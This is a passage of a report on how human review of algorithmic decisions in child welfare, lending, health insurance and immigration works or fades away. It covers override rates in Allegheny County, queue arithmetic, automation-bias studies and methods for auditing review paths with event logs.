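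A correct score is also only the model's prediction from the right data, and the child's actual situation may have been different. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that these screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. Ten years after the launch, fewer staff can have that experience. Still, the study recorded trained staff making real decisions, which laboratory experiments on deference to software (covered in the next section) can't do. The fault was also an accidental version of the planted-error tests described later.

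### Racial gaps with and without the staff's judgment

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarizes a study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022). The study found that following the tool without any human judgment would have led to racially biased decisions, and that staff reduced the bias by overriding the tool when it was wrong.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call that comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work alone. They compared staff decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using more than 100,000 reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, the investigation rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children with similar scores and circumstances. The tool reduced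 that gap by 2.7 points, or 46%. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool.

Both findings can be true, since staff and software together may produce a smaller gap than either would alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues' comparison is better for judging whether the county should have adopted the tool. But the theoretical comparison is the relevant one for judging what the override adds, because it estimates what would happen if the county removed the override.

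The default had a large effect on high-scoring families. After adjusting for differences between cases, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimate that the share investigated rose from 51.6% to 78.3% for white children and from 58.7% to 77.6% for Black children. The racial gap nearly vanished because investigations rose more for white families than for Black families. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the additional investigations were needed. Rittenhouse and colleagues make no claim about whether the narrower gap left families better off.

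### Pressure to agree

Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed the county's call screeners. The county's 2024 review reports that some felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also felt the county discounted their feedback. They didn't know which data the tool used or how much each item counted, so some reran it with slightly different details to see what changed the score, and one asked a researcher to explain it.

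The screeners still disagreed with the tool when their own understanding of a case led them to. They used details of the allegation to work out what was happening in the family and why, then judged whether the score made sense. So they kept using the override even though doing so had drawbacks for them. Some may still have accepted scores they doubted, so the high override rates don't show that staff felt free to disagree.

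### What kept the override in use

No study has tested which features of the system mattered most, but several differ from the cases in earlier sections. Staff may have information that the tool's data on past court cases and benefits can't include, such as a caller's report that a child is alone in the house tonight. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, reportedly signed denials without opening the patient's file.

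A person must also decide every neglect call, including those under a protocol. The screener forms a view before running the tool, and the supervisor who can override the default already handles the case. Exceptions don't go to a separate queue that the county could quietly stop staffing.

The workload leaves staff time for this. They make more than 80 decisions a day, according to the county's 2024 review. Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, put the figure at 14,000 to 16,000 a year, or about 40 a day, in remarks reprinted by NCJA, a US criminal-justice association. The county's 2019 summary identified 11 screeners who had handled many calls both before and after the launch. Even if those 11 were the entire staff, 80 decisions a day would be about seven each.

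Overriding a high score can also save the agency work, because closing the call frees an investigator for another family. The county investigated about 45% of the calls where it had a choice, both before and after the launch, probably because it investigates as many as it has the resources for. At the SBA and naviHealth, departing from the quick or expected result took more time or counted against the employee. In Allegheny County, disagreeing takes the screener some effort but may reduce investigators' work. A supervisor could therefore override the tool to reduce the workload rather than to serve the child. However, staff overrode wrong "mandatory" labels more often than right ones, which is evidence that workload isn't the whole explanation.

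### Were the overrides right?

A high override rate doesn't show that staff made better decisions than the tool would have. In the car-loan experiment described earlier, underwriters did worse than an algorithm on risky applications, and child-protection staff could be making similar mistakes.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's data allow a partial check. In 2019–20, staff chose not to investigate 928 high-risk cases, counting each child separately. Courts removed the child from home within 180 days in 2.8% of these cases (about 26), compared with 9.3% of the high-risk cases that staff did investigate. This suggests that supervisors chose not to investigate the less dangerous cases, but an investigation can itself lead to a removal, so the 2.8% would probably have been higher if someone had visited those homes. The county received another report about the child within 180 days in 36% of the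 uninvestigated cases, not much below the 40% for investigated ones.

Before the tool, staff closed about half of the cases that would have scored as high-risk, and 7.1% of the closed cases ended in removal within 180 days. With the tool, staff closed fewer high-risk cases, and fewer of those ended in removal. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince conclude that the tool and the policy changes around it brought modest improvements, but they warn that they can't separate the effects of the two or fully account for the pandemic. The first evaluation had found no evidence that screeners became more consistent.

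A stronger test would be to investigate a random sample of the calls that supervisors had decided to close. This would show how many children the supervisors had missed, but it would also put families through intrusive visits that a supervisor had thought unnecessary.

### Objections that an override can't meet

Some critics object to scoring families at all. Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants worried that such tools extend surveillance and perpetuate racism, and some said the money spent on them would do more good if it went to families. The county replied in its 2024 review that the concerns "did not appear justified". One reason it gave was that the groups hadn't seen evidence that tools like this one narrow racial gaps, but that evidence doesn't address the concern about surveillance.

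According to the incident report *Pennsylvania County's Family Screening Tool Allegedly Exhibited Discriminatory Effects*, a 2023 American Civil Liberties Union analysis found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. A supervisor's decision to close one disabled parent's case doesn't change how the model scores other disabled parents.

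The tool also predicts removal by a court, which is an action of the child-protection system and only an indirect measure of harm. If courts have removed some children too readily, the model learns to give high scores to families like theirs. The county's web page about the tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm".

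### The tool today

That page describes the tool as still in use and lists no evaluation later than 2019, although the county published the Stanford evaluation in 2023. The override figures above end in October 2020, so they can't show whether supervisors still depart from the tool as often.

Newer studies look at child-welfare scores more broadly. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and rarely changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history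 and lacked context. Wildeman did not find that they resisted the tools on principle.

*The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter critical of these tools, reported in July 2026 that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination by Allegheny County's tool had been open since 2022 without public findings. It also reported that the US health department was offering child-welfare agencies $6 million to try predictive software, including for decisions about hotline calls.

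## How human review disappears without a decision to remove it

Supervisors in Allegheny County could overrule their software and, according to published figures, regularly did. Reviewers at the SBA, Cigna and naviHealth had similar powers on paper. The main difference was in working conditions, such as queue length, screen layout and the targets reviewers had to meet. Managers can change all of these without changing the written procedure.

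### Five cases compared

The rows below start with the five conditions from the first section. Several entries are based on former employees' accounts, some of which the companies dispute.

| | SBA batch loans | Cigna's PxDx | naviHealth | Support at Home | Allegheny County |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right cases reach a person | Only in batches | Yes, every denial | Partly, since coordinators had to request extensions | Yes | Yes, every neglect call |
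| Can see the file | No | Unclear, but doctors reportedly didn't open it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has time to read it | No | No, 1.2 seconds on average | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently |
| Can change the outcome | On paper | On paper | Yes, doctors can | No | Yes, supervisors can |
| No penalty for doing so | Slow reading hurt output figures | Unclear | Longer stays counted against coordinators | Department monitors attempts | Some staff felt pressure |
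| Who changed what | Agency asked for batch approval | Managers put cheap tests on a batch-denial list | Managers tied staff goals to the forecast | Government ended overrides of funding levels | County brought in a tool with an override |
| Did anyone approve ending real review? | Agency approved batches but kept the two-person rule on paper | Lawyers reportedly approved the system | No known approval | Yes, in law | Review continues |

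Only the Australian government formally took away reviewers' authority. In the three American failures, reviewers kept their authority but lacked something else. Laws and policies usually specify who may decide a case, but reading time depends on a budget and access to the file depends on software, so reviewers can lose either while the policy stays the same. Too little is public about FHA lenders or Uber's reviewers to fill in a column for them.

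### When the queue outgrows the staff

Reviewers can read every referred case properly only if

applications per day × referral rate × minutes per case ≤ reviewers × productive minutes per day

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a day, refers 8% of them to human reviewers and allows 15 minutes for each referral. The 800 referrals take 200 hours. A reviewer with six productive hours a day can read 24 files, so the lender needs about 33 reviewers.

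With only 20 reviewers, the lender has 120 hours of review time a day. The reviewers can cut the average review to nine minutes, or read 480 files properly and leave 320 for the next day, when another 800 arrive. If they take the oldest files first, an applicant referred on the 30th working day waits 20 working days before anyone opens the file. In the seventh week, the lender would start to miss the 30-day US deadline for loan decisions, so its managers have to act well before then.

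Hiring more reviewers can fail to keep up with a growing workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, considers a workload that grows by a percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount. It concludes that supervision eventually fails even if it is strengthened, and that extra capacity only postpones the failure. For example, a lender might start with 800 referrals a day and enough staff to review 1,200. If referrals grow by 20% a year and the lender adds five reviewers a year, referrals exceed what the staff can review just after the fourth year. Doubling the original staff delays this by less than four years.

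Loan applications don't grow by 20% a year indefinitely, but a sudden surge creates the same shortage much faster, as it did at the SBA. *Flow-by-Flow* calls the usual result of overload "an invisible collapse of review quality". It proposes limiting the work that reaches reviewers, so that an organisation must decide openly whose case waits. A journal can cap submissions fairly easily, but the paper concedes that public institutions would need legal reforms first.

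### Three ways to clear the backlog

The lender's managers can stop the backlog from growing by raising each reviewer's target from 24 files a day to 40, which cuts six minutes from each review. This appears in the accounts as a productivity gain. But an officer might have used those six minutes to contact the applicant, and the electrician in the first section got his loan only because an officer asked for his hospital letter.

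The lender can instead refer fewer cases. Lowering the referral rate from 8% to 4.8% produces the 480 files a day that 20 people can read. If applicants are spread evenly through the lender's referral band of 590 to 650, the band has to shrink from 60 points to 36. If the lender trims both ends equally, the band becomes 602 to 638. The electrician's score of 605 is just inside it, so his file still goes to an officer. If the lender raises only the lower limit, to 614, he is refused automatically. An analyst could describe either change as recalibration.

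The third response is a timeout, a setting that applies the software's recommendation to any case nobody has opened by a deadline. If 20 reviewers read at the proper speed, the timeout would decide 40% of referrals. Managers can present it as a promise of faster service, and the log will still show 800 referrals and 800 outcomes. No public record shows a timeout in any of the five cases above, so this report includes it only on the basis of the arithmetic.

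All three responses reduce the daily reading from 200 hours to 120, and a reasonable manager could defend any of them. A bank that finds its officers never change the decision on a particular kind of case, even after careful reading, should probably stop referring those cases. The problem arises when a bank makes the change to fit the number of available staff and gives a technical reason afterwards.

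A referral rule can hide that sort of choice quite well. In simplified form, and assuming that reviewers catch every mistake, the rule is to refer a case if

chance that the software is wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of the review

If a review costs $10 and a wrong refusal costs the lender $200 in lost profit, it pays to refer cases with more than a 5% chance of error. If the lender also counts $1,800 of harm to the applicant, the threshold falls to 0.5%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) tested a rule of this kind on an environmental problem. With the same software and cases, the share sent to a person rose from 1.7% when a miss was assumed to cost the same as a review to 44.0% when it was assumed to cost 500 times as much. An analyst under pressure to shrink the queue could therefore do so by entering a lower figure for harm.

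The paper also simulates reviewers who make mistakes and lets the referral rule account for their accuracy. This is sensible, but it could produce a spiral at an overloaded lender. Rushed reviewers catch fewer errors, which makes referral look less worthwhile, so the lender refers fewer cases instead of giving reviewers back their six minutes.

### Agreeing is easier than disagreeing

Even a reviewer with enough time may find that disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. This is partly true of Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool of the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. IPIC applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends which case staff should consider next and for what action, such as preparing to remove someone from the country.

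Privacy International, a campaign group in London, obtained redacted training manuals for IPIC and described the steps in its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025). A caseworker may accept a recommendation without giving a reason. To reject one, they must explain why and update other Home Office systems so that IPIC does not recommend the person again. In removal cases, they must choose the reason from a drop-down list headed "why do you want to reject this case", and they have five days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection.

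Privacy International argues that this design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations. In an earlier dispute over access to the documents, recorded in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that it has no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not itself start the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system.

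If so, the difference in effort is smaller than it appears from the buttons, since accepting also leads to more work. The manuals say staff are asked why they reject a case in order to find faults in the rules or data, which is a good reason. The deadlines may differ simply because the Home Office will want to act on accepted cases soon. But a caseworker with a long queue who is unsure about a case still has to explain rejecting it and doesn't have to explain accepting it.

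The ICO accepted that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, but it was ruling on a freedom-of-information request, not on whether the Home Office complied with data-protection law. In August 2025, Privacy International asked the ICO to examine that question. The group's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, gives no outcome. The published documents don't show how often caseworkers reject recommendations, so they are evidence of how the Home Office designed the tool, not of how staff use it.

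Reviewers also risk more blame for disagreeing with the software than for agreeing with it. If a reviewer agrees with a wrong recommendation, part of the blame falls on the software, but if she wrongly disagrees, the blame is hers alone. When she is right to disagree, often nobody notices, because the fall she prevented never happens. She may therefore go along with the software even when she thinks it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. This pressure exists even without a warning like the one at the Polish job centres, though such a warning makes it worse.

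*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says reviewers have real authority only if overriding carries "no career cost under a throughput metric". naviHealth's targets would not meet that condition if managers used them as former staff describe. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal paper on AI in government, suggests that for the highest-stakes decisions reviewers should have to justify their conclusion, not simply affirm or deny the software's output. Reviewers would then have to write a justification even when they agreed with the software.

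Requiring reviewers to justify agreeing with a recommendation would remove the shortcut, but it would add work. If a lender's reviewers agree with 90% of 800 recommendations a day and spend two minutes justifying each agreement, that adds 24 hours of work each day, which would take four more reviewers. Without the extra staff, reviewers would probably paste in the same sentence each time.

### Do people defer to software?

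The argument so far depends on reviewers responding to workload and incentives. A common alternative explanation in discussions of human oversight is automation bias, a tendency to follow software too readily, but the experimental evidence for it is mixed.

The most relevant study is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for a job. For the lending part of the experiment, they received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay.

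The researchers trained models to predict how well each applicant would do. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. A "fair" model left out both. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 474 of them the fair model, 477 the generic model and 460 no software. They told participants which kind they had and that the generic model could lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended partly on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

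Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, but they followed neither very often. Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the software.

The advice still affected who got chosen. Without software, participants somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led participants to discriminate against both women and Italians. Even a weak influence can matter a great deal at scale. If advice tips 2% of the 100,000 decisions a bank makes each year, it changes 2,000 of them.

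Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that they had observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. The Commission's policy lab has given quite different impressions of the same experiment. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not it was fair. Both summaries are correct, since participants went against the software nearly half the time but its bias still affected their decisions.

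The participants had no case files, growing queue or manager, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would act at work. Follow-up interviews with 13 of them gave some indication. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer, weren't willing to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

More recent work also finds less blind deference than the usual account suggests. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking default judgments, which courts issue when someone who has been sued doesn't respond. When the AI was wrong, people with its advice tended to do worse than people without it, which suggests over-reliance, but the differences were small.

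*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a laboratory study in which algorithmic advice changed only 7% of participants' predictions. In a trial with real judges, those who saw a risk tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. The judges would have reached many of the same decisions without the tool, so the 70% overstates how often they deferred to it. Several 2025 studies cited in the review found frequent overrides, and one found that some judges did better than the algorithm.

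It matters more whether people depart from the software's recommendations in the right cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports Sele and Chugunova's finding that human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations, where they were needed most. The same paper describes a more encouraging trial at Georgia State University, where about two-thirds of academic advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm didn't have. Staff in Allegheny County, who could read the family's records, also did fairly well when the displayed score was wrong. Having useful information of their own seems to help reviewers a good deal, though these studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

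### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that the evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, he argued, because an agency can answer any complaint about the software by pointing to the person who has the last word. That person also takes the blame if something goes wrong.

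The SBA's assurance that people made all its loan decisions fits the second criticism closely.

Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that there is evidence its form of oversight works. He wants the public to be able to review that case afterward. He doesn't propose keeping the software and removing the people. Walter (2023) took a similar position in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time. He recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it if the tests find that it fails to prevent harm.

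There are good answers to the pessimistic part of Green's argument. The results from Allegheny County suggest that effective human review is possible. A legal duty to review can also help people after review has failed. Cigna's patients can argue in court that a doctor's click was not enough only because their plans and California law required a doctor's decision. Removing human discretion also doesn't guarantee that a government will scrutinise its software, since Australia removed the override without fixing the formula.

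The value of weak human review depends on what an organisation would do if it could not claim human oversight. If it would give up a flawed system, the oversight rule keeps that system in use, as Green fears. If it would run the same system without people, even a weak reviewer may be better than none. Organisations probably differ on this. A public agency might be unwilling to automate fully, while British lenders can now do so for most loans.

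### How shortcuts become normal

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the American sociologist Diane Vaughan, explains how people can move away from a safe practice without ever choosing to. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets. After each safe return, they widened the range of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, and each step looked to them like sound engineering.

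Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, studied the 1994 incident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. In *Friendly Fire* (2000) he describes "practical drift", in which local practice slowly separates from written procedure. Each unit had adapted the rules to its own work, which caused no trouble while the units worked separately. When they had to work together, each assumed the others were still following the original rules.

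Manual review is open to both problems. An officer who skips the bank statements on a busy Friday usually sees no bad result, so on Monday the statements seem less necessary. A lender gets almost no sign that it wrongly refused someone, whereas shuttle engineers could inspect the seals after a flight.

Snook's mismatch can arise between departments. The people who build the score may tolerate odd errors because they expect an officer to catch them, while officers read less because they believe the score is well tested. The SBA took a similar risk when it counted its software as one of two reviewers.

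### The approval gap

This kind of drift would be easier to stop if someone had to approve each step. Many organisations have formal change control, a procedure for testing, approving and recording changes before they take effect. It normally covers the statistical model and the written policy, but other managers often control staffing, queue rules, screen design and targets, and change them as part of running the business.

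The invented lender with 33 reviewers could lose its manual exception path within a year in this way:

1. In February, the finance director freezes hiring. By May, 20 reviewers are left.
2. In June, the operations manager raises the daily target from 24 files to 40.
3. In August, a designer moves bank statements to a second screen so that the first one loads faster.
4. In October, the IT department lets any case unopened after five days take the software's recommendation, to cover holidays.

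Each of the four managers had a sensible reason for the change and the authority to make it, but none had the authority to end human review. The credit committee, which must approve any change to the scorecard or lending policy, had nothing to vote on, so nobody approved the end of human review. The policy still requires a loan officer to review every application in the band.

The 2026 US guidance on model risk probably doesn't cover simple referral rules, so it leaves room for this gap. UnitedHealth had an internal AI Review Board for nH Predict, but nothing public shows whether the board also considered the staff targets tied to the forecast.

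In November 2022 the Home Office began using the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. When the Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked for the tool's data-protection and equality assessments, the Home Office referred it to the ones for IPIC. Privacy International infers that the new tool never had its own. The Home Office called the tool "an interim non-IPIC solution" with the same core principles as IPIC. But caseworkers had to enter some of the new tool's data by hand, which IPIC did not require, so an assessment of IPIC could easily miss data-entry mistakes. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023.

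An organisation could narrow the gap by requiring the policy's owner to approve any change that reduces reading time below a set minimum, alters which cases reach a person, hides part of the file, or affects how managers judge reviewers. This would slow ordinary management, and might be too slow in an emergency. A temporary change with an expiry date would be a fair compromise. If the SBA had set an expiry date for batch approvals, it would have had to reconsider them when its workforce had grown, instead of continuing them until August.

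Requiring approval for each change does not guarantee that human review will survive, though. NASA held formal reviews before every shuttle flight, and Vaughan found that the reviewers came to accept the damaged seals. A committee that sees only one small request at a time may approve all four of the lender's changes.

### Which cases fit slow drift?

None of the five cases in the table is a clear example of slow drift. In Australia, at the SBA and at Cigna, officials or managers made deliberate choices, even if the SBA and Cigna never announced that they were ending real review.

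naviHealth comes closest to the approval gap. Its managers deliberately set targets tied to the forecast, but there is no evidence that anyone approved a plan to stop coordinators from using their judgment.

Bank managers' adjustments to business credit scores shrank, and Allegheny County's override rate fell. Both changes also look like drift, but they have other possible explanations.

In a better-documented example, deference to a tool faded instead of growing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their own habits. Deference evidently doesn't always grow when staff are left alone with a tool.

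A gradual decline in review may still be common. Investigators and journalists depend heavily on documents, and a deliberate change tends to leave some, such as the contractor's email about approving 500 loans at once. An officer who reads a little less each month has no reason to write to anyone about it. Public cases therefore likely overrepresent deliberate changes.

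## How to detect a review path that is no longer used

People may stop using a review path without documenting the change, but an officer's software usually records when she opened each case, when she signed it and what she decided. An auditor can use these records in a four-step audit: mapping the written review path, reconstructing the actual one, measuring how much review still takes place, and testing how many mistakes reviewers catch.

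### Mapping the written path

The auditor first establishes the route a case is supposed to take. For the electrician's lender, the auditor collects the lending policy, the referral band of 590 to 650, the design of the officer's screen, her daily target, and any deadline after which the software decides without her. The auditor also notes who can change each of these and when someone last did. The policy alone would not show a hiring freeze or a new timeout.

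The auditor should then put a test application through the live system. She logs in as a reviewer, tries to open the file, enters an override, and checks the next morning whether the override is still there. This test takes about a day and would expose files that reviewers can't open, as with the SBA's batches, or an overnight program that resets every override.

Official descriptions of a process can leave out the part an auditor most needs. An anonymous Dutch lender gave Eindhoven University of Technology its records of applications for personal loans and overdrafts, which the university published for two data-analysis competitions, the Business Process Intelligence (BPI) Challenges of 2012 and 2017. The university's *8th International Workshop on Business Process Intelligence 2012* (2012) summarises the lender's procedure. A customer applies online, software runs some checks, staff phone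 for missing details, and the lender posts an offer if the applicant is eligible. When the customer returns the offer, staff assess it, ask for anything missing and make a final assessment before approval.

That summary covers only successful applications. The lender approved 2,246 of the 13,087 applications in the 2012 records, and an auditor would have to work out from those records who refused the others.

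### Reconstructing the real path

An event log is a table with one row for each step taken, giving the case number, the step, the account that performed it and the time. Sorting the rows by case and time shows the path each case took. Specialists call this process mining. The table below condenses one application from the 2017 log, as reproduced in *Process mining on the loan application process of a Dutch Financial Institute* (Blevi, Delporte and Robbrecht, 2017).

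| Time | Account | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 September 2016, 13:34 | User_1 | Creates and submits the application |
| 22 September, 18:54 | User_91 | Starts completing the application |
| 22 September, 19:46 | User_91 | Sends the offer |
| 26 September, 12:37:27 | User_132 | Resumes the follow-up call |
| 26 September, 12:37:48 | User_132 | Suspends the follow-up call |
| 23 October, 08:00:46 | User_1 | Cancels the application and the offer |

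User_1 is probably software, because it created and submitted the application in the same second and, as Blevi and colleagues found, was far more active than any other account. If so, two people worked on this application. One of them, User_132, spent 21 seconds on it, probably phoning a customer who didn't answer. The application was cancelled almost four weeks later, more likely because the lender was waiting for the customer than because a slow reviewer let it time out. Since a call this short can look like a nominal review, the auditor needs to ask staff what each step means before drawing conclusions from its timing.

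The 2012 log shows more clearly which decisions software made alone. Account 112 was active every day, around the clock, so Bose and van der Aalst concluded in *Process Mining Applied to the BPI Challenge 2012* that it was automated. It handled 3,429 refusals. Bautista, Wangikar and Akbar counted the same number of applications that the lender refused instantly with no staff effort in *Process Mining-Driven Optimization of a Consumer Loan Approvals Process*, and these are presumably the same cases. They make up 26% of all applications and 45% of the 7,635 refusals.

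So nobody looked at the applications of nearly half the people this lender refused. The written procedure includes automatic checks, so this isn't evidence of drift. To find drift, an auditor would calculate the share of instant refusals for each month and look for changes that nobody had approved. The 2012 log covers less than six months, which is a short period for finding such changes. The 2017 log covers the same lender's 31,509 applications from 2016, but the lender had installed a new workflow system in between, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *13th International Workshop on Business Process Intelligence 2017* (2017). Differences between the two logs could therefore come from how each system records work.

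Account 112 also took part in three approvals, which Bose and van der Aalst recommended investigating. An employee may have approved the loans while the system recorded its own account name, or the software may have approved loans that only staff were supposed to approve. The lender could probably find out which happened by checking the three files.

About 7% of events in the log have no account name, and these events appear in 27% of the applications. *The Dutch's Real World Financial Institute* (2017), a paper that used the same log, notes that it is unclear whether some recorded tasks involved any human work. An auditor should therefore get a list of automated accounts from the IT department before counting any event as human review.

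This kind of reconstruction is getting easier. *PMAx* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote code to answer five questions about the 2017 log, such as where applications waited longest. The researchers checked the code by hand and found that it worked correctly. None of the questions was about whether a person had really reviewed a case, so an auditor would still have to ask that.

### Comparing the log with the procedure

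Conformance checking compares the path in the log with the path in the procedure, step by step. Suppose a lender's procedure for referred cases has four steps:

- A: the officer receives the referral
- B: she opens the bank statements
- C: she opens the credit report
- D: she signs the decision

She may do B and C in either order, so ABCD and ACBD both follow the procedure. In one case the log shows ACCD. Software lines up the two sequences so that as few steps as possible are left without a partner:

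| | | | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procedure | A | C | B | – | D |
| Log | A | C | – | C | D |

Three steps match. B is missing from the log, so the officer never opened the bank statements. The extra C means that she opened the credit report twice. If each mismatch costs 1, the case scores

fitness = 1 − (cost of the mismatches ÷ cost if the log were empty) = 1 − 2/4 = 0.5

An empty log would score 4 because all four required steps are missing. The loan steps are invented, but the letters and the score come from Adriansyah and Buijs's *Mining Process Performance from Event Logs*. An auditor would normally give a skipped step a higher penalty than a repeated one. She should also count the cases in which B is missing, because an average score can hide them.

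Adriansyah and Buijs applied the method to the 2012 log and got a fitness of 0.99 for the main application steps. They had derived their process model from the same log and then adjusted it by hand. That was reasonable for finding bottlenecks with little background information about the lender, but it would be circular in an audit. If officers had stopped opening bank statements, a model derived from their recent work would leave out that step, and every case would appear to follow the procedure. The auditor should compare the log with the last formally approved version of the procedure.

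Some apparent deviations are harmless. In the 2012 log, the refusal step was missing 327 times and the cancellation step 72 times. The total, 399, equals the number of applications still undecided when the log ended, so the "skipped" steps were probably ones the lender hadn't reached yet.

### Seven measures and their blind spots

Once the auditor knows which events represent human work, she can calculate the following measures. Each one can give a false alarm or fail to show that review has stopped.

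| Measure | Definition | Blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referral rate | Cases sent to a reviewer ÷ all cases | Can stay steady while the system sends the wrong cases |
| Override rate | Reviewed cases where the reviewer departs from the recommendation ÷ all reviewed cases | Depends on the software's error rate as well as the reviewer's care |
| Share of files opened | Reviewed cases where the reviewer opened the evidence before signing ÷ all reviewed cases | An open file may go unread, and some screens open it automatically |
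| Review time | Time from opening a case to signing it, less interruptions and time spent on other cases | A reviewer can leave a file open during lunch |
| Simultaneous sign-offs | Decisions signed by one reviewer within a few seconds of another ÷ all sign-offs | She may have read all the files first and signed them together |
| Timeouts | Referrals that the system closes without a human decision ÷ all referrals | Staff may click through unread cases just before the deadline |
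| Appeal reversals | Appeals that change the outcome ÷ all appeals decided | Most people with a wrong decision may never appeal |

*Review time* takes the most care to calculate. Bose and van der Aalst found one employee at the Dutch lender working on two to five applications at once. Counting the full time each application was open would have credited that employee with more minutes than had passed, so they divided overlapping time equally between the open cases. If an officer has one file open from 9:00 to 9:20 and another from 9:10 to 9:20, the first gets 15 minutes and the second gets five. For this employee, the correction cut the average time for assessing an application from 547 seconds to 373.

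How the time is defined can matter even more than the correction for overlaps. Blevi and colleagues measured validation time in the 2017 log in three ways. It averaged 1.6 days from the start to the end of a single validation task, 5.2 days from the first such task on an application to the last, and 2.4 days when they split the work by user. All three include hours when the application was waiting, so none of them measures reading time.

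Missing records and forgotten logouts distort the figures further. In the 2012 log, Bautista and colleagues found 1,037 more task endings than beginnings, and 293 tasks that appeared to last between 500 and 5,000 minutes, probably because employees had left them open overnight or over a weekend. A few such tasks can raise an average a lot, so it's better to report the median and the share of cases below a minimum reading time, which the auditor can set by timing careful reviewers on sample files. Very short times, like Cigna's, are usually stronger evidence than long ones, since an average of ten minutes would not prove that anyone had read anything.

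*Simultaneous sign-offs* can be misleading because one click may create several events. At the Dutch lender, the events for approving, registering and activating a loan were typically less than a millisecond apart. The auditor should look for decisions that one person signed at almost the same time on different applications, and ignore near-simultaneous events on the same application.

Checking *appeal reversals* also requires checking who appeals. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an appeals process by the number of appeals, since people may not know about it or may fear the consequences of using it. It recommends testing whether people can actually use the process and whether someone new re-examines the case. Cigna's appeals had a high success rate, but that rate reveals little about the people who never appealed.

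The same paper recommends combining correction rates, reasons and review times with a close reading of individual cases, because a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight. Similarly, for firms that use AI to write research software, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the rate at which people intervene doesn't show whether they understand the code or only react when it fails.

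### No overrides in 3,000 reviews

Suppose an auditor finds that officers reviewed 3,000 cases and overrode none. The true override rate could still be above zero, because a rare event can fail to occur by chance. If that rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no overrides is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. By this shortcut, known as the rule of three, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%.

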